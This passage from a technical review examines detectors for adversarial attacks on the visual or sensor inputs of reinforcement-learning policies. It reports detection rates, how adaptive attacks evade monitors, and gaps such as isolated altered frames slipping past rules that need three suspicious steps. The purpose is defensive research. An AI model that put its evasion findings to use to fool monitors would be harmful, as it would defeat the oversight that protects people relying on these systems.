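The first number is the *variance discrepancy*. For each set of images, Zhou and colleagues calculate how similar the features of every pair are, from 0 to 1, and subtract the average from 1. The result is the spread of the set:

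$$V = 1-\text{average similarity between pairs}, \qquad \mathrm{VD}=\left(V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{incoming}}\right)^2$$

If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of incoming images 0.5, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.5, and the discrepancy is 0.01.

The second number, the *perturbation-based covariance discrepancy*, compares how noise changes the features of incoming and clean images. Zhou and colleagues make 200 noisy copies of each image and record how its features vary across the copies. Attacked images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, so noise should shift their features more.

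USAD combines the two numbers into one score and uses a *permutation test* to decide whether the score is too high. It mixes the incoming and clean images, divides them at random into two new groups, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. If the real score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, it raises an alarm. When all the images are clean and independent, it raises a false alarm in at most 5% of batches.

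Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on classifiers of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, with an attack that altered 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. They report a 100% detection rate at each pixel count, both for USAD and for the variance discrepancy alone. The 10-pixel attack changes about 1% of the image, and the same share of an Atari frame would be about 70 pixels.

That result doesn't show whether a detector can find the change in a single frame. Each test used a batch of 50 images, all altered by the attacker. The variance discrepancy is computed from pairs of images, so it can't be computed for one image, and the other half of USAD also needs at least two. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a detector for individual images after USAD has flagged a batch, or ranking the images in the batch by how much each contributes to the score.

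They also measured how the detection rate falls when most of the batch is clean. The test used a dense attack that changed each value by at most 8 levels, with 100 clean images for reference. The table shows the percentage of batches that USAD flagged.

| Share of images attacked | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
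| 5% | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 36.6 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 11.1 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 4.4 (none attacked) | 8.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

The Breakout attack of 2019 altered six frames out of 535, or about 1.1%. When 1% of the images in a batch of 500 were altered, USAD flagged 6.1% of batches, barely above its allowed false-alarm rate of 5%. So a test that detects a ten-pixel change in every image of a batch could easily miss a larger change in one image out of a hundred.

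Zhou and colleagues derive a rule for how much more data the test needs. Halving the share of attacked images requires about four times as many images, counted by an effective number

$$N=\frac{nm}{n+m}$$

for $n$ clean and $m$ incoming images. With $n=100$, this number can never exceed 100, so the rates in the table level off as the batch grows. To detect attacks on 1% of images as often as USAD detects attacks on 10% in a batch of 50, the rule requires an effective number of about 3,300. Even with an enormous reference set, that means about 3,300 incoming frames, or nearly four minutes of Atari play, in which the attacker has altered 33.

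The permutation test also assumes that images are independent, but consecutive video frames look very much alike. A window of ordinary frames from one part of a game may differ from the reference set just because the ball is on the left. Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on video from an action-recognition dataset, comparing 40 frames from each of 65 attacked videos with clean frames of the same class. It detected 81.5% of the attacked videos and raised no false alarms. However, the attack spread its changes over many frames, and a controller in use rarely has clean footage of such a similar scene for comparison.

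### The curvature test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen developed a test for reinforcement learning that does judge each frame separately. It measures how the policy's confidence responds to a small, deliberate change in the frame. Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers on the received frame $s$, and define the cost

$$J(s)=-\ln \pi(a^*\mid s)$$

which is close to zero when the policy is almost certain of $a^*$. The detector takes four steps.

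1. It calculates the *gradient* $\nabla J$, which gives the rate at which the cost rises or falls as each pixel changes.
2. It makes a small change $\eta$ to the frame, raising or lowering each pixel according to the sign of its gradient.
3. It compares the new cost with the cost that the gradient predicted:

$$\mathcal{L}=J(s+\eta)-\big[J(s)+\nabla J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

4. It raises an alarm if $\mathcal{L}$ is too many standard deviations from its average over clean frames.

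$\mathcal{L}$ would be zero if the cost changed in a straight line, so it measures the cost's *curvature*. Suppose the policy gives its preferred action a probability of 90%, which is a cost of about 0.11, and the gradient predicts that the change will raise the cost to 0.51. On a clean frame the cost might rise only to 0.21, so $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.30. On an attacked frame it might rise to 0.49, so $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.02. If clean frames average −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the attacked frame is more than five standard deviations from that average.

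Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen give a reason to expect this difference. They model the attacker as searching for a nearby frame that minimises $J(s)+D(s)$, where $J$ is now the cost of the wrong action that the attacker wants and $D$ is a penalty for differing from the clean frame. At this minimum, the sum can't curve downwards in any direction, so if the penalty curves upwards by at most $c$, $J$ can curve downwards by at most $c$. Clean frames have no such limit, because training adjusts the network and not the frames.

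On seven Atari games, clean frames mostly had negative values of $\mathcal{L}$, and attacked frames had higher ones. The table shows the percentage of attacked frames the test detected at a threshold that flags 1% of clean frames. The Elastic Net attack is the Carlini-Wagner attack with a second penalty, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

| Game | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic Net |
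|---|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 99.7 | 91.0 | 77.7 |
| RoadRunner | 100 | 98.8 | 94.3 |
| Alien | 100 | 94.5 | 87.5 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Boxing | 99.4 | 85.6 | 77.0 |
| Pong | 100 | 85.0 | 73.6 |
| Robotank | 99.9 | 71.3 | 81.5 |

The curvature test detected the Elastic Net attack less often than the Carlini-Wagner attack in six of the seven games. This is weak evidence that sparser changes are harder for the test to detect, because the attacks may differ in other ways and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't report how many pixels the attacks changed. They also didn't test an attack limited to a few pixels.

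The theory doesn't cover such an attack either. A penalty that counts pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no curvature to limit. The search by Qu and colleagues also stops as soon as the action flips, so it won't necessarily end at the lowest point in the neighbourhood.

Other attacks break the same assumption. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that produces each perturbation in one step, without searching around the frame. The perturbation is limited by its L2 norm, so it can spread over the whole image. The curvature test may still detect attacks that depart from the theory. It caught at least 99.4% of the frames altered by FGSM, which also takes a single step. Someone would have to run the test on few-pixel attacks to find out whether it detects them. This would take little compute, since each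 frame needs only one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner showed that detection rates can be misleading when measured against attacks that ignore the detector. They re-examined ten published methods for detecting altered images, many with strong reported results, and bypassed all ten with attacks designed to take each method into account. The methods included smoothing, trained classifiers and statistical tests on features, so the problem isn't confined to one approach.

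Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures by showing how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier. Suppose the detector accepts a clean frame, and whenever an attacker changes one or two of its pixels, either the detector raises an alarm or the policy still picks the same action as on the clean frame. A defender who receives the frame with one altered pixel could then recover the original action.

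1. Try every possible change to one pixel of the received frame.
2. Keep the versions that the detector accepts. The clean frame is among them, because changing one pixel back restores it.
3. Use the policy's action on any version that remains. Each one differs from the clean frame by at most two pixels, so the action must be the original one.

In general, a detector that withstands changes up to some size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to half that size. Robust classifiers are hard to build, so claims of robust detection deserve scepticism too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, described earlier, tested two classifiers trained against sparse attacks. The better one stayed correct on 58.0% of small images when an attacker could change 20 pixels. A detector that caught every harmful change of up to 40 pixels, with few false alarms, would imply a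 classifier that stays correct on nearly all of those images under the same 20-pixel attack.

The main limit of Tramèr's result is that the implied classifier may be far too slow to use. For one altered pixel in an Atari frame, the defender has to try about 1.8 million versions, which a computer could do after the event but not between two frames. For five altered pixels, there are more than $10^{29}$ versions. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier does. The result also concerns only detectors that withstand every change up to a given size. It doesn't rule out a detector that catches most attackers with limited time or knowledge, such as an attacker who can make only 400 trials per frame. Nor does it show that detection is hopeless when the defender has other information that the attacker can't alter, since that information may also make the right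 action easier to work out.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector against attacks designed to evade it. The first had defeated the noise-based detector in earlier research. It brought that detector's detection rate below 2% in all six games they tried, but the curvature test still caught between 86% and 99% of the altered frames. The second, a version of Carlini-Wagner adapted to the curvature test, was more effective, reducing the test's average detection rate over seven games from about 86% to 63%. Rates under this attack ranged from 38% in Seaquest to 85% in RoadRunner.

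These detection rates are probably too favourable. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that perturbations that were harder to detect changed the policy's action less often, and they considered only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the policy's performance. An attacker who accepted a weaker effect could presumably lower the detection rate further. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also designed both the detector and the attacks, and an outsider might find a stronger attack.

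If each of six altered frames has a 38% chance of raising an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is 94%. But at the same threshold, the detector also raises about five false alarms in a clean game of 535 frames, so an operator couldn't treat a single alarm as proof of an attack.

USAD's performance depends heavily on the choice of adaptive attack. The first attack that Zhou and colleagues designed against it changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels. USAD still flagged 82% of batches of ten images and every batch of 30 or more. Detection using the variance discrepancy alone fell from 100% to 19% on batches of ten, which suggests that the noise-based half of USAD kept the combined test working.

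Zhou and colleagues' second attack looked for the smallest change that would fool both the classifier and the detector. USAD flagged only 45% of batches of 50 in which every image had been attacked. PFD, a recent detector for individual images, caught none of the images altered by an attack of this kind designed for it. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.072, which is about a twelfth of the first attack's limit if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues give no detection rate for a version of the second attack that ignores the detectors, so we can't tell how much of the drop in detection comes from evading them and how much from the small size of the changes.

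Neither study includes an adaptive attacker who can change only a few pixels. Such an attacker has fewer ways to fool the policy, and having to evade a detector would rule out some of them. In a plain scene, this could make the attack much harder, because a filter can easily spot a pixel that stands out from its surroundings, and a fainter change may not alter the policy's action. In a scene full of natural specks, the attacker has many more options that would evade the detector.

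## Can a detector find the change in the sequence of inputs?

Each video frame usually follows from the ones before it, so a detector can predict the next frame and compare the prediction with what arrives. This should work well against restrictive attacks, because a suddenly altered pixel doesn't follow from the previous frame. These detectors have done well in tests, but most of the attacks in those tests lasted a long time. Some of their alarm rules could never flag a single altered frame, however obvious the change.

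### Predicting the next frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an early detector of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*. Their method, *visual foresight*, uses a second network to predict the next frame of a game from recent frames and the policy's recent actions. The network needs the actions because they determine much of what moves on the screen. For example, if the policy has just moved the paddle left, the next frame should show it further left.

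At each step, the detector does the following.

1. It predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. It runs the policy on the frame that actually arrived.
3. It runs the policy on the predicted frame.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.
5. After an alarm, the policy acts on the predicted frame instead of the one that arrived.

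This test resembles the median-filter test, but it compares the real frame with a predicted frame instead of a smoothed one. A median filter deletes the Breakout ball, but a good predictor draws the ball where it should be, so the policy should choose the same action on both frames unless someone has tampered with the real one. However, a predictor can also leave out the ball, because drawing an object that covers one or two pixels barely reduces the average error over 7,056 pixels that the network is trained to minimise.

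Comparing actions instead of pixels keeps harmless prediction errors from causing alarms. For example, a blurred score display in a predicted frame won't cause an alarm if the policy ignores the score.

Lin and colleagues trained each predictor on a million frames, or about 18 hours of play at 15 decisions a second. The policies that generated these frames took a random action 30% of the time, which presumably helps the predictor in situations a skilled player rarely reaches, such as the aftermath of a successful attack.

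### The test on five games

The games were Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. Lin and colleagues used three dense attacks, which could change every pixel by up to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one grey level. They attacked each frame with a 50% chance and counted an altered frame as an attack only if it changed the policy's action.

Lin and colleagues tested visual foresight against three detectors that examine one frame at a time. The first used a median filter. The second used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The third switched off random parts of the policy network and measured how much the output varied. They report that visual foresight compared favourably with all three in every game, as shown in graphs of *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) against *recall* (the detection rate).

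A detector's precision when half of the frames are attacked is a poor guide to its precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered frames and flags 5% of clean ones. If half of the frames are altered, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If six out of 535 are altered, it raises about 5 correct alarms and 26 false ones, so its precision is about 17%.

In three games, Lin and colleagues also attacked in runs of 200 frames, about 13 seconds each. The difference between the two sets of action probabilities tracked these runs closely, even though the predictor was working from altered frames by then. Lin and colleagues explain that the attacker designed the changes to mislead the policy, so they hardly affect the predictor. That is plausible for changes of less than one grey level, but a white pixel on a black background might well affect both networks.

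The detector also depends on accurate predictions. Lin and colleagues tested six versions of the Pong predictor, saved at different stages of training, and the more accurate ones detected attacks better. They expect the method to work in games and in controlled settings such as indoor robotics, but consider the open world much harder because scenes vary so much and the immediate future is uncertain.

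Lin and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector, but they describe two things such an attacker could do. The attacker could start altering frames earlier so that the prediction is wrong too, but this requires altering more frames. The attacker could also design a frame that makes the predictor produce a misleading image, though they knew of no predictor that anyone had fooled this way.

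### What one altered frame does to a predictor

Suppose an object moves two pixels to the right at every step. The predictor adds 2 to the last position it received. At step 4 only, an attacker makes the object appear at position 30.

| Step | True position | Observed position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 18 | 32 | −14 |
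| 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

The predictor makes one large error when the altered frame arrives and another when the true scene returns. After that the errors are zero again, even if the attack has worked. For example, the altered frame might make a car steer towards the oncoming lane. The predictor receives the steering command as an input, so it correctly predicts that the car will move into that lane. The errors will increase again only if the car gets into a situation that the predictor's training data didn't cover.

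A predictor with a longer memory takes longer to recover. If it estimates the object's speed from the last two positions, the errors are 14, −28 and 14 before they return to zero.

The errors also depend on how consistent the false frames are with each other, so a long attack can leave less evidence than a short one. If the attacker shows the object at 30, then 32, then 34, and so on for a hundred steps, the predictor in the table makes only two large errors, at the start and end of the attack. Six altered frames scattered through a game would cause twelve large errors.

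Visual foresight could go wrong on the clean frame that follows an altered one. The predictor may copy the attacker's pixel into its next prediction, and the policy may then choose different actions on the clean frame and the predicted one. The detector would raise an alarm about the clean frame and make the policy act on the contaminated prediction. An engineer could avoid this by replacing the rejected frame with its prediction, both in the predictor's memory and in the policy's stack of four frames.

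### Averages and maximums

Whether a detector catches two brief errors depends on how it combines the scores from different steps. Suppose clean errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average size of 1, and one altered frame causes two errors of size 5. Over a window of 50 steps, these two errors raise the average from 1 to about 1.16. About one clean window in 15 has an average that high by chance, but only about one in 300 contains an error of 5 or more. The largest error is therefore much better evidence of tampering than the average.

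The gap grows with the length of the window. Over a game of 535 frames, the two errors raise the average by about 0.015, which is less than half the average's normal variation between games. Only about 3.5% of clean games contain an error of 5 or more.

AD³, Tekgul and colleagues' action monitor, suits long attacks because it accumulates evidence over an episode. It first learns from clean play how often each action follows another. During a new episode, it measures the same frequencies and calculates their KL divergence from the clean ones. It raises an alarm if the divergence is far enough above a threshold during a set time window.

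In the game Freeway, AD³ had perfect precision and recall in 12 of 15 set-ups. But Tekgul and colleagues designed it for attacks that continue throughout an episode. If an attacker changes only six isolated ones in a game of 535 actions, about 2% of the pairs of consecutive actions change, which would hardly affect the statistics AD³ relies on.

Using the maximum also has a drawback, because any single unusually large error triggers an alarm, even without an attack. A ball reappearing after a lost life or a car emerging from a tunnel could cause such an error.

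### Detecting and repairing altered readings

The same choice between average and maximum arises when a system has many sensors. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protected policies for five simulated robots whose observations contain 11 to 376 readings. Their detector is an autoencoder with a memory, so it takes earlier observations into account when it reconstructs each new one. They trained it only on clean data, so it should reconstruct tampered observations badly.

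The detector raises an alarm if the error in any single reading exceeds a threshold. This suits sparse changes, which may barely affect the average error. For the robot with 376 readings, the largest change allowed was 0.15. If an attacker changed one reading by that much, and the autoencoder reconstructed the true value, the largest error would be 0.15 but the average over all readings would be 0.0004. After an alarm, a second network, the *denoiser*, estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate.

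Xiong and colleagues tested four kinds of attack that could alter all of the readings, but only when the policy's estimate of future reward was low, for example when a robot was about to fall. (Kos and Song had attacked when the estimate was high.) Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for a low estimate to do as much damage as possible while attacking as few steps as possible. Their test is therefore more relevant to attacks on few frames than the visual foresight test, which altered half of all frames.

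The detectors missed less than 4% of altered observations. On clean data, the worst detector raised false alarms in 5% of steps. False alarms were more common in a few attacked runs. For one policy that controlled Hopper, the one-legged robot, the detector missed practically no attacks, but its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, fell to 0.82. This implies that about three in ten alarms were false.

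False alarms did little harm because the policy then acted on an estimate that was usually close to the true input. With the defence running and no attack, the policies kept between 91% and 100% of their usual reward. The repair was less consistent under attack. One policy for Humanoid, the robot with 376 readings, earned 5,438 without an attack. Under the four attacks, it earned at most 585 without the defence and at least 4,042 with it. A policy for the four-legged Ant earned 5,538 in normal conditions but only 1,042 under one attack, even with the defence.

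Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to keep the reconstruction error low. In the worst case, this reduced the defended policy's reward by a further 28%. In other cases, the reward rose, once by 63%. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the original attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack shouldn't do much less damage than the original. The increases in reward suggest that these attacks were poorly optimised, and that a better one might do more damage.

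Another weakness of an autoencoder is that its input includes the observation it reconstructs. If it is too flexible, it may reproduce a tampered reading accurately and leave no error to detect. A network that predicts each observation before it arrives can't copy a tampered reading in this way.

### Predicting a range of outcomes

A predictor also has to allow for chance. If a ball may bounce either left or right, a network that makes one prediction will tend to put it in the middle, which is wrong either way. To deal with this, Haider, Roscher and colleagues trained several networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, 2023). Franzmeyer and colleagues found that this detector failed to detect illusory attacks.

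In one version of the method, the detector samples several predictions from each network and scores the observation by its squared distance from the nearest prediction. Suppose the predictions for the ball's position are 38, 41, 59 and 62. If the ball appears at 60, the nearest prediction is 59 and the score is 1. If an attacker makes it appear at 90, the nearest prediction is 62 and the score is 784.

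Haider and colleagues aim to detect any severe disturbance of the process the policy was trained on. They report better detection than existing methods on test scenarios they designed themselves.

### Eight detectors and nine anomalies

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) offer a more independent comparison in *OOD-RL-Bench*, where "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. They tested this method and seven others on LunarLander, a simulation in which a policy lands a spacecraft with three engines. The observation has eight readings: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for the rate of rotation, and one for each of the two legs, showing whether it is touching the ground.

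They fitted each detector to 30 clean episodes of up to 500 steps, and tested it on 20 episodes for each of nine anomalies. Five anomalies altered the recorded observations:

- random noise in every reading
- readings that drop to zero at random
- readings shuffled in time
- a sudden shift of all readings to a different range
- readings that arrive late

The policy had flown these five sets of episodes on clean observations, so the tests don't include the effects of any wrong actions. The other four anomalies altered the simulation while the policy was flying:

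- an engine command that sticks
- movements exaggerated by a constant factor
- the same exaggeration, but only when the policy fires the main engine
- an exaggeration that builds up over 200 steps

Mittag and colleagues measured performance mainly by the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing. They compared each anomalous episode with clean scores from the same step numbers. They also set the threshold to detect 95% of anomalous steps and measured the share of clean steps that raised an alarm. They measured the delay at each detector's own threshold and recorded it as 334 steps, the rest of the episode, if no alarm came. The table shows averages over the nine anomalies.

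| Detector | What it measures | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dynamics | distance from the nearest predicted next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | how rare the state is in clean data | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | how far several predictors differ | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
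| Autoencoder | reconstruction error | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average clean state | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | how fast the path leaves a similar clean path | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | running total of deviations | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

The probabilistic dynamics detector had the highest AUC but the longest delay, so a high AUC does not guarantee a timely alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. Anomalous steps usually scored higher than clean steps at the same point in the episode, but they often stayed below the threshold until the episode was nearly over.

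Some anomalies were also much easier to detect than others. For each anomaly, the next table shows the detector with the highest AUC, and the shortest average delay that any of the eight detectors achieved.

| Anomaly | Best detector | AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Its delay | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
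| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Late readings | Probabilistic dynamics | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Exaggerated movement | Probabilistic dynamics | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Exaggerated only with main engine | Probabilistic dynamics | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 | 145.9 |
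| Gradual exaggeration | Probabilistic dynamics | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 | 81.3 |

The detectors did well when the readings themselves looked wrong, but badly when the readings were genuine observations delivered up to ten steps late. Their performance also depended on the size of the anomaly. For exaggerated movement, the probabilistic dynamics detector's AUC rose from 0.608 when movements were 15% too large to 0.927 when they were 2.2 times their normal size.

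### No anomaly was brief

Every anomaly in OOD-RL-Bench began at step 166 and lasted until the end of the episode, so the benchmark doesn't directly test tampering that lasts only one or a few steps.

The detection delays give some indirect evidence. The best detectors raised an alarm at the first anomalous step in almost every episode with noise, shuffled readings or the sudden shift, so they would have raised the same alarm if the anomaly had lasted only one step. But these were large changes, and the noise and the shift affected all eight readings.

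The anomaly that occurred only when the main engine fired is the closest to sparse tampering, and it was the hardest to detect. The detector with the highest AUC almost never raised an alarm. CUSUM had the shortest delay, but its AUC of 0.470 was no better than guessing, so its alarms were probably unrelated to the anomaly. Mittag and colleagues say that CUSUM suits sustained changes better than brief ones, but here it did poorly even on most of the sustained ones.

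This anomaly's low AUC is partly due to how the benchmark labels steps. Every step after step 166 is labelled anomalous, including those when the main engine was off and nothing was altered. If the engine fired in 27% of steps, a detector that recognised every altered step and could only guess on the rest would have an AUC of about 0.64, close to the measured value. If only one step out of 334 were altered, the same detector would have an AUC of 0.5015. The benchmark would need different labels and shorter anomalies to measure how well detectors catch restrictive attacks.

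Mittag and colleagues tested one policy in one environment with eight readings, and they note that image-based systems need separate testing.

### Errors that grow without an attack

Prediction errors also vary during a clean episode. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they typically rise later in a sequence, especially near the end or when the system makes contact with something. A detector may therefore raise an alarm because of this trend, even if an anomaly has had no effect.

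Mittag and colleagues found the same problem. The Lyapunov detector had an AUC of 0.901 when they compared late anomalous steps with early clean ones, but it also reached 0.812 in clean episodes, where there was nothing to detect. Its AUC fell to 0.539 when they compared steps at the same point in the episode.

This trend could help a well-timed attack, because a wrong action often matters most during contact, such as when a craft lands or a ball reaches the paddle. If prediction errors on clean frames are already large at those moments, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms may let an altered frame through. An engineer could set a separate threshold for each phase of the task, but this requires enough clean examples of every phase.

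### False frames that fit the sequence

A plausibility test catches attacks that show the policy something that couldn't have happened. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack, SHIFT, whose false images look realistic and follow from earlier ones. SHIFT replaces the whole image. One version, SHIFT-O, keeps most of the true scene but changes something important, such as by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the policy a continuous but false sequence of events.

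The table shows the average reward per episode when SHIFT attacked the quarter of steps where the choice of action mattered most. AirSim is a driving simulator, and the other environments are video games. DMBP is an existing defence that uses recent observations to reconstruct the true image.

| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I | SHIFT-O with DMBP | SHIFT-I with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
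| Pong | 21.0 | −20.8 | −21.0 | −9.8 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 19.6 | 6.2 | 31.0 | 14.6 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 50 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 160 | 0 | 4,300 | 80 |
| Doom | 75.4 | 55.0 | −326.0 | 65.4 | −256.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 22.8 | 9.4 |

SHIFT-I did more damage in every environment, but it changes more than the targeted quarter of the steps, because it keeps showing false images between them so that the sequence stays consistent. Only SHIFT-O leaves the other three quarters of the images unchanged. Sun and colleagues also tested SHIFT-O on 15% of steps with DMBP running, and the AirSim reward was 28.1. They didn't test any rate close to the 1% of frames changed in the Breakout attack.

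They then tested two automated detectors, in Freeway only and with SHIFT active at every step. Both measured how much consecutive images differ, using the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the effort needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into that of the next. One detector raised an alarm if the distance was more than five *median absolute deviations* (MADs) above the clean median for three steps in a row. The MAD is a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. The other detector was a CUSUM test.

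The two detectors gave the same result for every attack. They detected all four dense attacks that could change pixels by up to 15 grey levels, and one of the three limited to a single grey level. They missed the other two single-level attacks, as well as a one-degree rotation of the image, a slight sideways shift, and both versions of SHIFT. Sun and colleagues report only whether each attack was detected, without giving detection rates.

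The MAD detector couldn't catch an isolated altered frame, however large the change. Such a frame differs from the frames before and after it, so it can cause at most two large distances in a row, and the rule requires three. An attacker could replace one frame with a white image without triggering an alarm. Requiring several suspicious steps in a row is a common way to reduce false alarms, but it can make a detector miss the shortest attacks.

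A detector trained to recognise generated images did no better. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary images from the same kind of generator, but less than 5% of those from SHIFT.

### Three properties that no attack combined

Sun and colleagues claim that no existing attack has all three of the following properties, and they call this a *trilemma*.

- It changes the meaning of the scene, for example by removing a pedestrian.
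- It is consistent with the history that the policy has observed.
- It stays faithful to the true state, so that the false images remain close to the real ones.

SHIFT-O changes the meaning of the scene while staying close to the true one, but its changes, such as a pedestrian suddenly vanishing, don't fit the observed history. SHIFT-I also changes the meaning and fits the history, but it moves far from the true scene. Faint dense attacks fit the history and stay close to the true scene, but they don't change its meaning.

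Sun and colleagues observed the trilemma in the attacks they compared, but they haven't proved that a better attack is impossible. The trilemma also matters less for a policy without a defence, because faint changes can ruin that policy's performance without changing what the image shows.

Like the faint dense attacks, a one-pixel attack usually counts as consistent with the history under Sun and colleagues' test. They first replace each image with the nearest one that the environment could really produce, which for a frame with one stray pixel is normally the clean frame. A detector that predicts individual pixels applies a stricter test and could still flag the stray pixel.

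Such a detector may have the most trouble when an attacker moves a small object slightly. If the Breakout ball covers one pixel, an attacker can move it one position to the side by changing two pixels. The false position might be well within the predictor's normal error but still change the policy's action. None of these studies tested this attack. It should be less of a problem at higher resolutions, where moving an object means changing many more pixels.

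Detectors that rely on plausibility therefore protect better against attackers who can change only a few pixels than against those who can replace the whole image. Replacing the image takes more resources, including full access to the input and a model of the environment. SHIFT needed about 0.2 seconds per image on a powerful desktop computer, which is three times the interval between decisions in an Atari game, though faster hardware would shorten that time.

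Against an attacker with those resources, making the predictor more accurate won't necessarily help, for the same reason that no monitor can detect a perfect illusory attack. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a single observation of the true state would expose SHIFT-I. The detector would have to get that observation from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as an independent sensor.

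## Are alarms early and rare enough to act on?

Alarms in a car are usually not both early and rare enough to act on. A monitor that checks every video frame raises too many false alarms to justify braking each time, and if it waits for more evidence, a short attack may be over before it responds. Alarms are much easier to act on when a policy recommends a drug dose every four hours, because it makes few decisions and there is time to check each one.

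### How often is an alarm right?

A monitor that checks 30 frames a second checks 108,000 an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% would cause 1,080 false alarms an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. To limit false alarms to one a day, the monitor would have to flag no more than one in 2.6 million clean frames.

Judging whole episodes instead of frames reduces the number of alarms, but nearly all of them will still be false if attacks are rare. Suppose attackers tamper with one episode in a million, and a monitor detects 99% of attacked episodes and flags 3% of clean ones. In a million episodes it raises about 30,000 false alarms and one correct one. In general, if attackers tamper with a share $p$ of episodes, and the monitor has a detection rate $D$ and a false-positive rate $F$, the chance that an alarm is correct is

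$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly changes the result. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.003% makes about one alarm in 31 correct, and making half of the alarms correct requires a rate of about one in a million. Tests of these detectors are far too small to demonstrate such a rate. Pintor and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 clean steps. Even 1,000 independent clean cases without a false alarm would show only that a detector's false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such cases without a false alarm.

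Computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a small office network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are correct. If the detection rate drops to 70%, 58% are still correct. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are correct, even with perfect detection.

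The rate of one attack in a million episodes is an assumption, since nobody knows how often attackers will target these systems. If a company has been threatened and expects an attack in one episode out of 100, the monitor in the example would be right in 25% of its alarms.

A monitor can be worth having even if only one in 30,000 of its alarms is a real attack. An attack is still about 33 times as likely after an alarm as before it, and responding makes sense if the harm it prevents is more than 30,000 times the harm a needless response does. That may be true if the response is to skip one video frame, but probably not if it is an emergency stop on a motorway. Some false alarms are also useful because they reveal other faults, such as a dirty lens.

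### Waiting for more than one alarm

A monitor can cut false alarms by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row. At 30 frames per second, if 1% of clean frames look suspicious, independently of each other, three in a row occur only about once in nine hours. But glare or rain that makes one frame look suspicious probably affects the next one too. If each suspicious clean frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a monitor that waits for three in a row raises about 135 false alarms an hour.

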